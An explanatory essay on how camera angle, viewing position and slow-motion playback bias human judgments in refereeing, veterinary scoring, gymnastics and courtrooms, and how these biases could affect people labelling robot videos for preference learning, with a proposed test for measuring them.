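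When people judge whether a gripper has picked up a ball, the main risk is that the camera angle hides the gripper or the ball, since the answer doesn't depend on how intentional the movement looks. A camera on the robot's wrist, like a body camera, shows little of the arm, but it can give a good view of the fingers. *ROVER* (2025) compared several automatic judges of robot tasks and found that all of them did worse with fixed cameras to the left or right of the robot than with the wrist camera. It suggests this is because the object or gripper was sometimes hidden from the fixed cameras. These judges were AI models, so people might do better with the wider view.

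Research on horses gives some evidence about how people judge the quality of movement. In *Effect of video angle on detection of induced front limb lameness*, Valle, Brown and colleagues (2024) filmed six horses from nine angles, both when the horses were sound and after the researchers had induced a mild lameness in a front leg. Three specialist vets scored the videos without knowing which ones showed a lame horse, and sensors on the horses confirmed the lameness.

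When lame horses trotted straight towards the camera, the vets agreed with each other on whether each of the six horses was lame. When the video also showed the horses trotting away, they agreed on only three. The researchers suggest that the horse's head movement, which reveals this kind of lameness, is harder to judge from behind. A longer video with a second view may therefore be worse than a short one from the right angle.

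The camera angle that produced the most agreement among the vets was different for lame and sound horses. With the camera to the right of the horse's path, the vets agreed on all six sound horses but only four of the six lame ones. With six horses in each group, a single disagreement changes the result by 17 percentage points. The horses also trotted separately for each angle, so their movement may have varied. Vets can agree and still be wrong, though lame horses did score significantly higher than sound ones from every angle.

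The vets also rated how easy each video was to judge, and these ratings didn't differ significantly between angles. If people who label robot videos are similar, asking them which camera they find easiest may not reveal which one gives the most consistent labels.

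## Observations of sports officials: position, angle and blocked views

Football officials judge each incident from wherever they are standing, and researchers can check the decision later using footage from other positions. Unlike people in most experiments, officials make decisions that affect a real match, and they see each incident only once. But nobody assigns them to positions at random, so it is hard to tell whether a bad position caused a mistake or merely coincided with an incident that was difficult to judge.

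### Sightlines and offside calls

An attacker is offside if, when a teammate plays the ball, the attacker is closer to the opponents' goal line than both the ball and the second-last defender (the last is usually the goalkeeper). The offside line is an imaginary line across the pitch, level with that defender. An assistant referee on the touchline tries to stay level with this line and raises a flag to signal offside.

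An assistant who isn't level looks across the pitch at a slant. Suppose the assistant stands $a$ metres nearer the goal than the defender, who is $d$ metres from the touchline. At a distance of $y$ metres from the touchline, the assistant's sightline through the defender lies

$$x(y) = a\left(1 - \frac{y}{d}\right)$$

metres on the goal side of the offside line, and a negative value means that it falls short of the line. An attacker on the goal side of the sightline looks offside.

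If the assistant is 1 metre too near the goal and the defender is 20 metres away, the sightline falls 1 metre short of the offside line at 40 metres. An attacker there who is onside by half a metre looks offside. At 10 metres, the sightline is half a metre past the offside line, so an attacker who is offside by 30 centimetres looks onside. Both errors reverse if the assistant is 1 metre too far from the goal:

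| Attacker's distance from the touchline | Assistant 1 m too near the goal | Assistant 1 m too far from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | Offside by up to 0.5 m looks onside | Onside by up to 0.5 m looks offside |
| 20 m | No error | No error |
| 40 m | Onside by up to 1 m looks offside | Offside by up to 1 m looks onside |

An assistant referee can realistically be a metre out of line with the offside line. Gonçalves, Coutinho and colleagues (2021), in *Match Analysis of Soccer Refereeing Using Spatiotemporal Data*, tracked the officials in one elite match and found that the assistants averaged between 0.7 and 1.04 metres from it.

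In *Errors in judging 'offside' in football*, Oudejans, Verheijen and colleagues (2000) proposed that assistant referees regularly make mistakes probably because of an optical error. They found that assistants often stood beyond the last defender. Professional assistants misjudged 40 of the 200 possible offsides that two elite youth teams acted out for the study, according to The Irish Times' *Offside illusions*. The researchers also analysed calls from the 1998 World Cup.

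The Irish Times points out that attackers could exploit the illusion. If the assistant referee is too near the goal, an attacker is less likely to look offside when running outside the defender on the near side of the pitch, or inside the defender on the far side.

### Seeing a runner ahead of the true position

The main rival explanation for offside errors is the flash-lag effect. When a light flashes beside a moving object, people tend to see the object ahead of where it was when the light flashed. In an offside decision, the pass acts as the flash and the attacker is the moving object. *The Time of Perception and the Other Way Around* (Baldo, Cravo and Haddad, 2007) describes several competing explanations of the effect, including that the brain extrapolates the object's path and that it takes longer to process the flash.

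Suppose, for illustration, that the effect is a tenth of a second. An attacker running at 13 kilometres an hour would then appear 36 centimetres too close to the goal. A defender running the other way at the same speed would appear 36 centimetres too far from it, making the total error 72 centimetres. Attackers usually run towards the goal, so the flash-lag account predicts too many offside flags wherever the assistant stands, while the optical account predicts errors in both directions, depending on where the assistant and players are.

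Gilis, Helsen and colleagues (2009), in *Interpretation and application of the offside law by expert assistant referees*, tested 70 international assistants shortly before the 2006 World Cup. Each judged about 30 situations that youth players acted out on a pitch. The assistants wrongly flagged 27.6 percent of onside attackers and missed 17.3 percent of offside ones. The researchers' counts give these error rates by position:

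| Assistant's position | Onside attackers wrongly flagged | Offside attackers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Too far from the goal | 23% of 1,063 | 16% of 92 |
| On the line, or up to 35 cm too far from the goal | 33% of 545 | 18% of 172 |
| Too near the goal | 42% of 131 | 17% of 89 |

The assistants in the middle row had almost no slant in their sightline, yet they flagged a third of the onside attackers, so some other cause must have contributed to these errors.

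Wrong flags become more common down the table, but position may not be the cause. The attacker was onside in 92 percent of the situations in the top row and only 60 percent of those in the bottom row, so the top row may contain more attackers who were well onside and easy to judge.

The defender's movement gives better evidence for the flash-lag account. When the defender ran towards the halfway line instead of standing still, wrong flags rose from 21.9 to 33.1 percent, while missed offsides fell slightly, from 18.7 to 15.6 percent. If the moving defender had only made the task harder, both kinds of error would probably have risen.

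Gilis and colleagues found the same excess of wrong flags when assistant referees judged computer animations, where their position on the touchline could not matter. The assistants wrongly flagged 31.3 percent of onside attackers and missed 11.3 percent of offside ones. However, they tended to flag when in doubt, which could produce wrong flags without any illusion.

Officials in the English Premier League mostly made the opposite error. *Offside decision making of assistant referees in the English Premier League* (2010) reports 868 errors in 4,960 situations: 773 missed offsides and 95 wrong flags. The paper suggests that instructions to give attackers the benefit of the doubt contributed to this. Instructions about doubtful cases can therefore outweigh a visual illusion, and the direction of the errors alone is not enough to tell what the officials saw.

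According to the same paper, the flash-lag account could explain all the wrong flags, and the optical account could explain 45.4 percent of the missed offsides. Neither figure is strong evidence for its account. The flash-lag account fits almost any wrong flag against an attacker running towards the goal, and an account that predicts one of two directions may be right about half the time by chance.

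Oudejans and two co-authors argued in *Helsen, Gilis and Weston (2006) err in testing the optical error hypothesis* (2006) that a study of the 2002 World Cup had misinterpreted their optical error hypothesis and used seriously flawed data. Helsen, Gilis and Weston replied in *Helsen, Gilis, and Weston (2006) do not err in questioning the optical error hypothesis* that they disputed the optical error only as the sole major explanation. This narrower claim is easier to defend, because a slanted sightline must cause some errors but can't explain wrong flags by assistants who are level with the defender.

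Eye movements may also contribute to offside errors. *Soccer Offside Judgments in Laypersons with Different Types of Static Displays* describes a third account, in which the attacker moves offside while the assistant referee's eyes are moving from the passer to the attacker. The paper notes that all the accounts can be true at once.

### Wide angles and close positions

The assistant has to notice when the passer kicks the ball and where the other players are at that instant. This is harder when the passer and the defender are far apart in the assistant's field of view. If the assistant is level with the defender, and the passer is $s$ metres farther from the goal and $y$ metres from the touchline, the angle between passer and defender is

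$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{s}{y}\right)$$

With $s = 7$, the angle is 41 degrees when the passer is 8 metres from the touchline and 19 degrees at 20 metres. A more distant assistant may therefore find it easier to watch both players.

Hüttermann, Noël and Memmert (2017), in *Evaluating erroneous offside calls in soccer*, analysed 355 offside flags from a season of Germany's top division, 49 of which were wrong. The error rate was 11 percent (33 of 302) when the assistant's viewing angle was below 40 degrees and 30 percent (16 of 53) when it was above. Assistants made fewer errors when they were farther from the players. This distance seems to have mattered more than the gap between the players, which was similar in correct calls (7.0 metres on average) and wrong ones (7.8 metres).

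Ten of the assistants also took a laboratory test in which they had to identify two groups of shapes at once. They could do this reliably when the groups were up to about 37 degrees apart horizontally. On the pitch, errors became common above a similar angle.

Hüttermann and colleagues did not test their match results for statistical significance, because the calls were not independent. The ten assistants who visited the laboratory made 157 of the 355 calls, so one person with unusual habits could influence the totals.

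Other match data don't show the same pattern. Mallo, Gonzalez Frutos and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of positioning on the accuracy of decision making of association football*, examined 165 possible offsides at an international tournament. Assistant referees made the fewest errors at angles of 46 to 60 degrees and the most above 75 degrees. With only 21 errors across six ranges of angle, the best range could easily be due to chance. The much larger Premier League study found that wide angles did not reduce accuracy.

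The results may conflict partly because the researchers counted different errors. The German study included only raised flags, while 89 percent of the Premier League errors were missed offsides. Wide angles could make assistants raise more wrong flags without making them miss more offsides.

A small experiment is consistent with the German result. *Gaze Behavior of Referees in Sport* (Ziv, Lidor and colleagues, 2020) describes a study by Luis and colleagues in which eight officials judged 24 filmed situations. They were more accurate when the angle between passer and receiver was under 35 degrees. At wide angles they made more errors from close up, but at narrow angles they made more from far away, where details are harder to see. The best viewing distance therefore depends on how far apart the relevant events are.

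### Penalty decisions and blocked views

The main referee moves around the pitch and often has players in the way. Johansen and Erikstad (2021), in *A Preliminary Analysis of the Importance of Distance, Angle, and Insight*, studied 42 possible penalties from one season of Norway's top division. The 42 came from 98 incidents that four elite referees had already reviewed, and the study used only those where all four agreed that the match referee had been right (28) or wrong (14). Two expert referees then judged the match referee's position from video. They rated the angle by whether the referee could see a gap between the players involved, and the view by whether other players blocked it.

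| Referee's position | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Under 10 m away | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| 10 to 20 m away | 14 of 22 (64%) |
| Over 20 m away | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| Good angle | 22 of 25 (88%) |
| Average angle | 2 of 7 (29%) |
| Poor angle | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Good view | 18 of 21 (86%) |
| Average view | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Poor view | 3 of 11 (27%) |

The paper lists every incident, so we can look at distance and view together. Six of the eight incidents more than 20 metres away also had a poor view, which could explain much of why referees seemed less accurate from far away. When the view was average or poor, referees were right in 1 of 3 incidents within 10 metres, 6 of 11 at 10 to 20 metres and 3 of 7 beyond that. Being close did not obviously help referees who lacked a good view, although these numbers are very small.

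The list also shows that referees gave 7 of 9 deserved penalties when they had a good view, 5 of 8 with an average view and 2 of 8 with a poor one. Most referees with a poor view seem to have treated a foul they couldn't see as no foul. They resemble the labellers in the earlier camera example who give credit only for what they see.

The study left out the 56 incidents that did not meet its test of agreement, which were probably the harder ones, so its percentages are not error rates for ordinary matches. The experts also had to work out the referee's view from television footage shot from other positions.

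Johansen and Erikstad describe an analysis of the 2014 World Cup by Hossner and colleagues, which found no significant effect of viewing angle on foul decisions. The analysis calculated the angle from positions on the pitch. At the same calculated angle, an official can have a clear view of one tackle and a blocked view of another, depending on which way the bodies and legs are turned, so the results of the two studies may not conflict.

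Evidence on distance is also mixed. Mallo and colleagues reviewed 380 fouls and found that, in the central part of the pitch, referees were most accurate from 11 to 15 metres. But they examined only fouls that the referee had given, so their analysis would miss penalties that the referee failed to give, which made up 11 of the 14 errors in the Norwegian study.

### Gymnastics judging and disputed answers

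Match studies need a correct answer to compare officials' decisions with, and experts may not agree on one even with several replays. In *Penalty kick or not?*, Bauch, Leyhr and colleagues (2026) showed 154 German referees, assistants and instructors 30 handball incidents, with slow-motion replays from several angles. The participants' answers matched UEFA's 84 percent of the time. When professional coaches and players judged 18 of the incidents, the three groups differed significantly on 11.

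Offside is a more factual call, but video can't always settle it either. An attacker running at 13 kilometres an hour moves 12 centimetres between frames of ordinary 30-frame-per-second video.

Neither problem arises when gymnastics judges only have to estimate an angle. In a cross on the rings, the gymnast hangs with both arms stretched out sideways and should keep them horizontal. In *Judging the cross on rings* (Plessner and Schallies, 2005), 40 gymnastics judges and 40 laypeople estimated from photographs how far the arms were from horizontal. Cameras at different positions photographed each cross at the same moment, so the posture was identical in every view.

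The judges did much better than the laypeople. Doing a second task at the same time affected the laypeople's estimates but not the judges'. But the judges still made larger errors as the camera moved away from the front.

The geometry explains why a side view is difficult. Moving the camera around the gymnast makes the arms look shorter without changing the height difference between hands and shoulders. For a distant camera at arm height, arms that are really $\alpha$ degrees from horizontal appear to be

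$$\alpha' = \arctan\left(\frac{\tan\alpha}{\cos\varphi}\right)$$

degrees from horizontal, where $\varphi$ is the camera's angle from the front. A 10-degree fault looks like 14 degrees from 45 degrees to the side, and like 19 degrees from 60 degrees to the side. Experienced judges evidently correct for some of this, but not all of it.

In *Influence of angle of view on judges' evaluations of inverted cross*, 16 Greek judges rated photographs of gymnasts holding a cross position upside down. Their ratings were more precise when the camera was at 45 degrees than at 0 or 90, so the front view is not necessarily best for every position.

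### Consequences for a fixed camera

An assistant referee's position changes from one call to the next, so some optical errors offset each other, but a fixed camera repeats the same error in every clip. Suppose a robot has to push boxes until they are level with a post 1 metre from the camera, and the camera is 20 centimetres too far along in the direction of the push. A box 2 metres from the camera will look level when it is 20 centimetres short, and a box half a metre away will look level when it is 10 centimetres too far. Labellers would teach the robot to stop short on the far side of the post and overshoot on the near side.

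A line painted on the table would let labellers compare each box with the line instead of sighting past the post. OpenAI gave labellers a similar reference by adding white lines to the grasping task.

The flash-lag effect could matter when labellers judge where a moving arm was at a particular instant, such as when a warning light came on. They may think the arm was farther along than it was, and the error would probably be larger for a faster arm. Pausing the clip at that instant avoids the problem, if the labelling software allows it.

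Showing two clips side by side also spreads the action across a wide viewing angle. On a monitor 60 centimetres wide, seen from 60 centimetres away, the centres of the two clips are 28 degrees apart, and events near the outer edges can be more than 50 degrees apart. If the offside results carry over, labellers may misjudge which of two robots finished first when they finish near opposite edges of the screen. No study of officials has tested this on a monitor.

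Unlike a referee, a fixed camera can't move to find a gap between the players. *Improving the approval of jumping techniques on the balance beam* reports that the fixed cameras used for video review in gymnastics, which usually film from the side, can leave parts of the athlete's body out of view. The penalty study suggests choosing a robot's camera position by checking whether the contact is visible in sample clips, since neither a short distance nor a standard angle guarantees it.

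If labellers treat hidden contact as the Norwegian referees treated hidden fouls, they will usually let it go.

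## Tests of ways to reduce the bias

Most of the remedies researchers have tested come from courts and sport, where viewers judge one event at a time. A few experiments have tried to improve preference labels by helping labellers notice details or follow a scoring rule. None of these experiments tested whether a remedy cancels the effect of a particular playback speed or camera angle.

### Telling viewers about the display

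In *Slow motion bias*, Hüttner, Sperl and Schroeger (2023) tested printing the playback speed on the video, which adds no viewing time. Their 12 videos showed four fouls from a college basketball game, each at normal, half and quarter speed. All 102 participants watched every video twice and rated how intentional the foul was on a scale from 0 to 10. For 56 of them, a stamp in the corner gave the speed.

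The stamp lowered ratings of perceived intent by a similar amount at every speed. Quarter speed still raised them by about as much with the stamp as without it, so there was no sign that the stamp reduced the bias. However, the effect of quarter speed was small, at 0.28 standard deviations, so an experiment of this size would have had only about a 30 percent chance of detecting a change even if the stamp had removed the effect completely.

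The stamp may have helped people judge how long the fouls really took, though the evidence is weaker than Steinhof and colleagues later suggested in their summary. Only people without the stamp thought the fouls took longer when they saw them at quarter speed than at half speed, but the stamp's influence on this speed effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.081). An earlier experiment with 239 people found a clearer correction.

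Warning people about the camera angle has not worked any better. In *Further Evidence of a Robust Point-of-View Bias in Videotaped Confessions*, Lassiter, Beers and colleagues (2002) showed 104 students a staged confession with the camera on either the suspect or the detective. An experimenter told half of them beforehand, "Do not allow the angle of the camera to influence your decision". On a scale from 3 to 27, students rated the confession 19.5 for voluntariness with the camera on the suspect and 16.7 with it on the detective. The warning did not significantly change that gap. The experimenter didn't tell students which way the angle would push them, so those who wanted to correct for it had to guess.

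In another experiment, with 87 students, half pressed a button whenever the suspect or detective did something informative. This was meant to focus them on the content, but the gap between the two camera angles was again almost three points. Discussing the confession in groups didn't remove the bias either. The researchers looked informally at what the 69 groups had talked about and found that none had mentioned the camera angle.

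People might try harder if they had to defend their answers. For *Accountability and the Camera Perspective Bias in Videotaped Confessions* (2001), Lassiter, Munhall and colleagues told about half of 63 students that they would have to justify their decisions to a local judge. The students then watched a half-hour confession and decided whether it was voluntary:

| Share who called the confession voluntary | Camera on suspect | Both equally visible |
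|---|---|---|
| Answers confidential | 76% | 43% |
| Expected to face the judge | 73% | 41% |

The students who expected to meet the judge thought harder. They listed an average of 4.3 important details, compared with 2.8 for the others, and connected them in more complex ways. But the gap between camera angles barely changed. With only about 16 students in each condition, the experiment could have missed even a large reduction.

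Paying labellers for careful work may well make their labels more careful, but these results give little reason to expect the extra care to remove a bias caused by the display.

### Changing what viewers see

If a team needs slow motion to make an event visible, it can also show the clip at normal speed. Caruso, Burns and Converse, who first reported the slow-motion bias, found in four further experiments with 2,737 people that seeing both speeds reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. In their simulated juries, slow motion alone multiplied the odds of a unanimous first-degree murder verdict by 3.42 compared with normal speed, while showing both speeds multiplied them by 1.55.

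As in the team's earlier simulation, requiring unanimity makes the effect on the group's verdict larger than the change in any one person. If a person again has a 76 percent chance of voting to convict after watching at normal speed, these odds correspond to an 84 percent chance after slow motion and 79 percent after both versions. By that estimate, adding the normal-speed version removes about two-thirds of slow motion's effect on an individual. Showing both versions takes longer, since a three-second event takes 12 seconds to watch at quarter speed and 15 seconds at both speeds.

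The best-supported change to camera angle is to make both people equally visible. In videos of confessions, this brought ratings into line with those based on audio or a transcript. An equal view takes no extra time, but it shows less of the suspect's face. Some police forces want a close view so that jurors can look for signs of lying, although Lassiter and colleagues note that untrained people are generally bad at spotting them. The same framing would make sense for clips of a robot and a person carrying a table together, but nobody has tested it on robot clips.

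When a robot works alone, the camera mainly has to keep the relevant part in view, and this may change from one step to the next. Jia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, describe software that chooses a new camera position for each step of a task in a simulated scene. It gives each possible position $v$ the score

$$Q(v) = f_1(v)^{w_1} f_2(v)^{w_2} f_3(v)^{w_3} f_4(v)^{w_4} f_5(v)^{w_5}$$

The five terms measure how much of the picture the relevant part fills, how many of its sides are visible, whether the camera faces its front, how the picture divides between that part and its surroundings, and how smoothly the camera moves from its last position. The weights $w_1$ to $w_5$ set how much each term matters. Because the terms multiply, good scores on four of them can't make up for a view that completely hides the part.

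Jia and colleagues showed 21 people videos of five tasks with kitchen appliances, such as cooking in an air fryer. Each task had three versions: one with planned camera positions, one with a fixed camera, and one with a camera chosen to show the surfaces of the whole appliance as evenly as possible. Participants rated qualities such as visibility and smoothness on a five-point scale. The planned version averaged 4.53, the fixed-camera version 2.24 and the even-coverage version 2.02. Participants ranked the planned version first in 101 of 105 comparisons.

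These people judged the camera work, not which of two behaviours was better. The same paper has some evidence on accuracy, but it comes from three vision-language AI models, which correctly identified the state of an appliance, such as a timer setting, in 69 percent of planned views and 51 percent of fixed ones.

On a high-end graphics card, the planning takes five to ten seconds per action for a kitchen appliance and about 20 seconds for a car or forklift. It also needs a 3D model of the scene and a list of the robot's actions, so it suits simulated robots much better than existing footage from a real camera.

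Planned cameras could also introduce a new bias. If two robots do a task differently, the software may film them from different positions, and one clip may have a more flattering view. Using the same camera path for both would reduce this risk, but a path that suits one robot may miss what the other is doing.

### Matching playback speed to the question

Under the football rules that Mather and Breivik discussed in 2020, video officials could use slow motion to establish facts, such as the point of contact in a foul or handball, but had to judge the intensity of an offence at normal speed.

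Mather and Breivik suggest relaxing this restriction, because the elite officials they tested did not see more intent in slow motion overall. Spitz and colleagues found harsher cards in slow motion, which is a reason to keep the restriction. Neither team compared officials under the restriction with officials who could choose their own speed, so the case for it depends on which conflicting result is a better guide to real matches.

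The basketball experiment by Hüttner and colleagues suggests that half speed might provide most of the benefit of slow motion with less of the bias. At half speed, participants were less likely than at normal speed to say that they couldn't identify the foul, and quarter speed brought no significant further improvement. Perceived intent did not detectably increase at half speed, but it clearly did at quarter speed. Half speed also takes half as long to watch as quarter speed.

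Four fouls are weak evidence for that conclusion. In the experiments with stick figures, perceived intent rose roughly in line with the slowdown, which suggests that half speed also has some effect, though it may have been too small to detect here.

A labelling team could apply the football rule by splitting its question in two. Labellers would first watch the moment of contact in slow motion and say whether the gripper touched the glass. They would then watch both clips at normal speed and choose the better one. This adds a question and a second viewing to each pair, and the slow version might still influence the choice. No one has tested the procedure on preference labels.

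The post on Mather's research blog, *Carusoa, Burns & Converse (2016)*, similarly recommends that courts show slow motion as briefly as possible and avoid repeating it. The advice is based on the idea that viewers get used to slow motion, but Mather's later results with football officials do not support this explanation. Keeping the slow part short is still sensible because it at least saves time.

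### Helping labellers compare clips

Researchers have tried the remedies in this group with people giving preference labels. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) began by asking 12 people to compare videos of a robot arm moving cans from a table into bins. One participant missed a minor collision between a can and the table. Several wanted information the videos couldn't show, such as how hard the gripper pressed.

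Lyu and colleagues then built a labelling system that supplies some of this information. It charts each clip's most unusual feature, such as its path length or number of collisions, next to the videos. Buttons replay key moments in a loop, with previews from whichever camera shows the event best. The system also starts with varied pairs, so labellers learn early what the robot can do.

They randomly assigned 42 people to this system or an ordinary one with two videos side by side. Everyone labelled 105 different pairs, plus ten repeats to test whether they would give the same answer again:

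| | Ordinary system | FARPLS |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer on repeated pairs | 79% | 89% |
| Total labelling time | 22.5 minutes | 31.3 minutes |
| Time per label | 12 seconds | 16 seconds |

If each labeller has a usual answer to every pair and departs from it at random, then, ignoring ties, 79 percent agreement means departing from it about 12 percent of the time, and 89 percent agreement means about 6 percent. Asking each person three times in the ordinary system and taking the majority answer would reduce the 12 percent to about 4, but would take three times as long. By the same estimate, FARPLS reduced it to about 6 percent and took 39 percent longer.

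It isn't clear which part of FARPLS caused the improvement. After each repeated pair, the system showed a message praising labellers who had been consistent or telling the others to stay attentive. Labellers using the ordinary system did not get these messages. Knowing that someone is checking could make people more consistent even if they never look at the charts.

Consistent labels can also be inaccurate. A chart that singles out a robot's long path may lead labellers to consistently penalise long paths more than they otherwise would, and the reward model would learn the same penalty. Because the charts are part of the display, they can cause their own presentation effects.

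Labellers can't easily tell whether they need this kind of help. The two groups gave almost the same middling answer when asked whether they might have overlooked important details, and their confidence did not differ significantly.

Some teams show labellers a score for each clip. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, had five volunteers compare simulated attempts to open a window, with a budget of 400 comparisons. The total reward for each clip appeared above it "only as a soft reference". The researchers did not collect labels without the scores, so it is unclear whether displaying them helped.

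An engineer who can show labellers a score computed from the true reward already has what the labels are supposed to reveal. If the score is instead based on a rough guess at the reward, labellers may copy the mistakes they were hired to correct.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tests the use of scores more systematically, along with two methods that require fewer resources. The aim is to get people to choose by return or by regret, whichever the learning software assumes.

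Showing people each clip's return or regret brought their choices close to the intended model. Training them to apply that model themselves also did this, and it doesn't require showing them each clip's true reward. But in a follow-up experiment, the training for one of the models did not carry over to a new task. The researchers think applying the model there may have been too tiring. A team might therefore have to repeat the training for every new task.

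The simplest method was to change only the wording of the question. This significantly changed people's choices in some settings and for some models, but not in all.

These methods could help with clip length, where much of the bias arises because labellers combine events differently from the software. They can't restore missing information, so someone who has learned to add up rewards perfectly will still get the wrong total if the robot's arm hides a broken cup.

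### Measuring the effect in a labelling project

A team can measure how much its own display matters by showing some pairs to the same person twice, under two different displays. Suppose the team plays clips at quarter speed and suspects that this favours clips in which the robot touches something. It could run the following test:

1. Choose pairs in which one clip contains a contact and the other doesn't.
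2. Show each pair to the same labeller twice, once with both clips at normal speed and once with both at quarter speed. Decide at random which speed comes first and which clip appears on the left.
3. Put dozens of other pairs between the two showings, so that labellers are less likely to remember their first answer.
4. Count the pairs on which the labeller changed their mind. Let $n_{\text{slow}}$ be the number where they chose the contact clip only in slow motion, and $n_{\text{normal}}$ the number where they chose it only at normal speed.

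If slow motion makes no difference, the two counts should be about equal. Otherwise, the shift it causes, in the same points as the Bradley-Terry model, is approximately

$$\delta = \ln\frac{n_{\text{slow}}}{n_{\text{normal}}}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_{\text{slow}}}+\frac{1}{n_{\text{normal}}}}$$

To see why, suppose the contact clip is $\theta$ points better than its rival at normal speed and $\theta+\delta$ points better in slow motion. The odds of choosing it are then $e^{\theta}$ and $e^{\theta+\delta}$. If the two answers are independent, the expected ratio of the counts is the slow-motion odds divided by the normal-speed odds, which is $e^{\delta}$. The quality difference $\theta$ cancels, so the team doesn't need to know which clip is really better. Labellers who remember and repeat their first answer reduce both counts in the same proportion, which makes the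 estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

For example, suppose labellers see 400 pairs at both speeds and make different choices on 116. They choose the contact clip only in slow motion on 76 of these, and only at normal speed on the other 40. The estimated shift is 0.64 points, with a 95 percent range of 0.26 to 1.02. This shift would turn an even split into 65 percent for the contact clip.

The number of pairs needed depends on how small a shift the team wants to be able to detect. The figures below give an 80 percent chance of detecting it, assuming that people change their minds on a quarter of the pairs:

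| Shift in points | An even split becomes | Pairs to show twice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 57% | about 1,400 |
| 0.5 | 62% | about 530 |
| 0.9 | 71% | about 190 |

At 12 seconds per label, as in the ordinary system that Lyu and colleagues tested, 530 repeats take a little under two hours. Slow motion would add to that time. The formula also treats every pair as independent, but one person with an unusual habit could account for many of the changes. It is therefore better for 20 people to label 20 pairs each than for two people to label 200 each. The team can check the result by recalculating it many times with randomly drawn sets of labellers.

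Some pairs should also appear twice under the same display, because people often change their minds for no particular reason. The robot navigation study by de Heuvel and colleagues had no such repeats, so its 67 to 69 percent agreement across views is hard to interpret. The 79 percent agreement in the ordinary system of Lyu and colleagues can't serve as a baseline, because their labellers judged a different robot doing a different task.

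If people change their answers more often when the display changes than when it stays the same, the display affects their choices, even if the team didn't predict how. But a display can also have a strong effect without raising the total number of changes. Suppose two clips are evenly matched at normal speed, and slow motion raises the chance of choosing one of them from 50 to 71 percent. Two independent answers, one at each speed, will still agree half the time, as they would with no shift. The test above therefore counts the direction of each change.

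The team should count "can't tell" answers separately for each display. If one camera angle often hides the contact, careful labellers may answer "can't tell", and leaving those pairs out would make that angle look better than it is.

Mixing both speeds in one session could also make the shift look larger than in a project that uses only one speed, because labellers can compare slow clips with normal ones. To check this, the team could randomly assign separate groups of labellers to each speed and compare how often each group chooses the contact clip. This requires more labellers, because differences between them no longer cancel out.

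If the estimated shift is close to zero and its range is narrow, the team can use whichever speed is quicker to label. If the shift is clear, force readings from the robot can help show whether slow motion revealed harmful contacts or made harmless ones look important.
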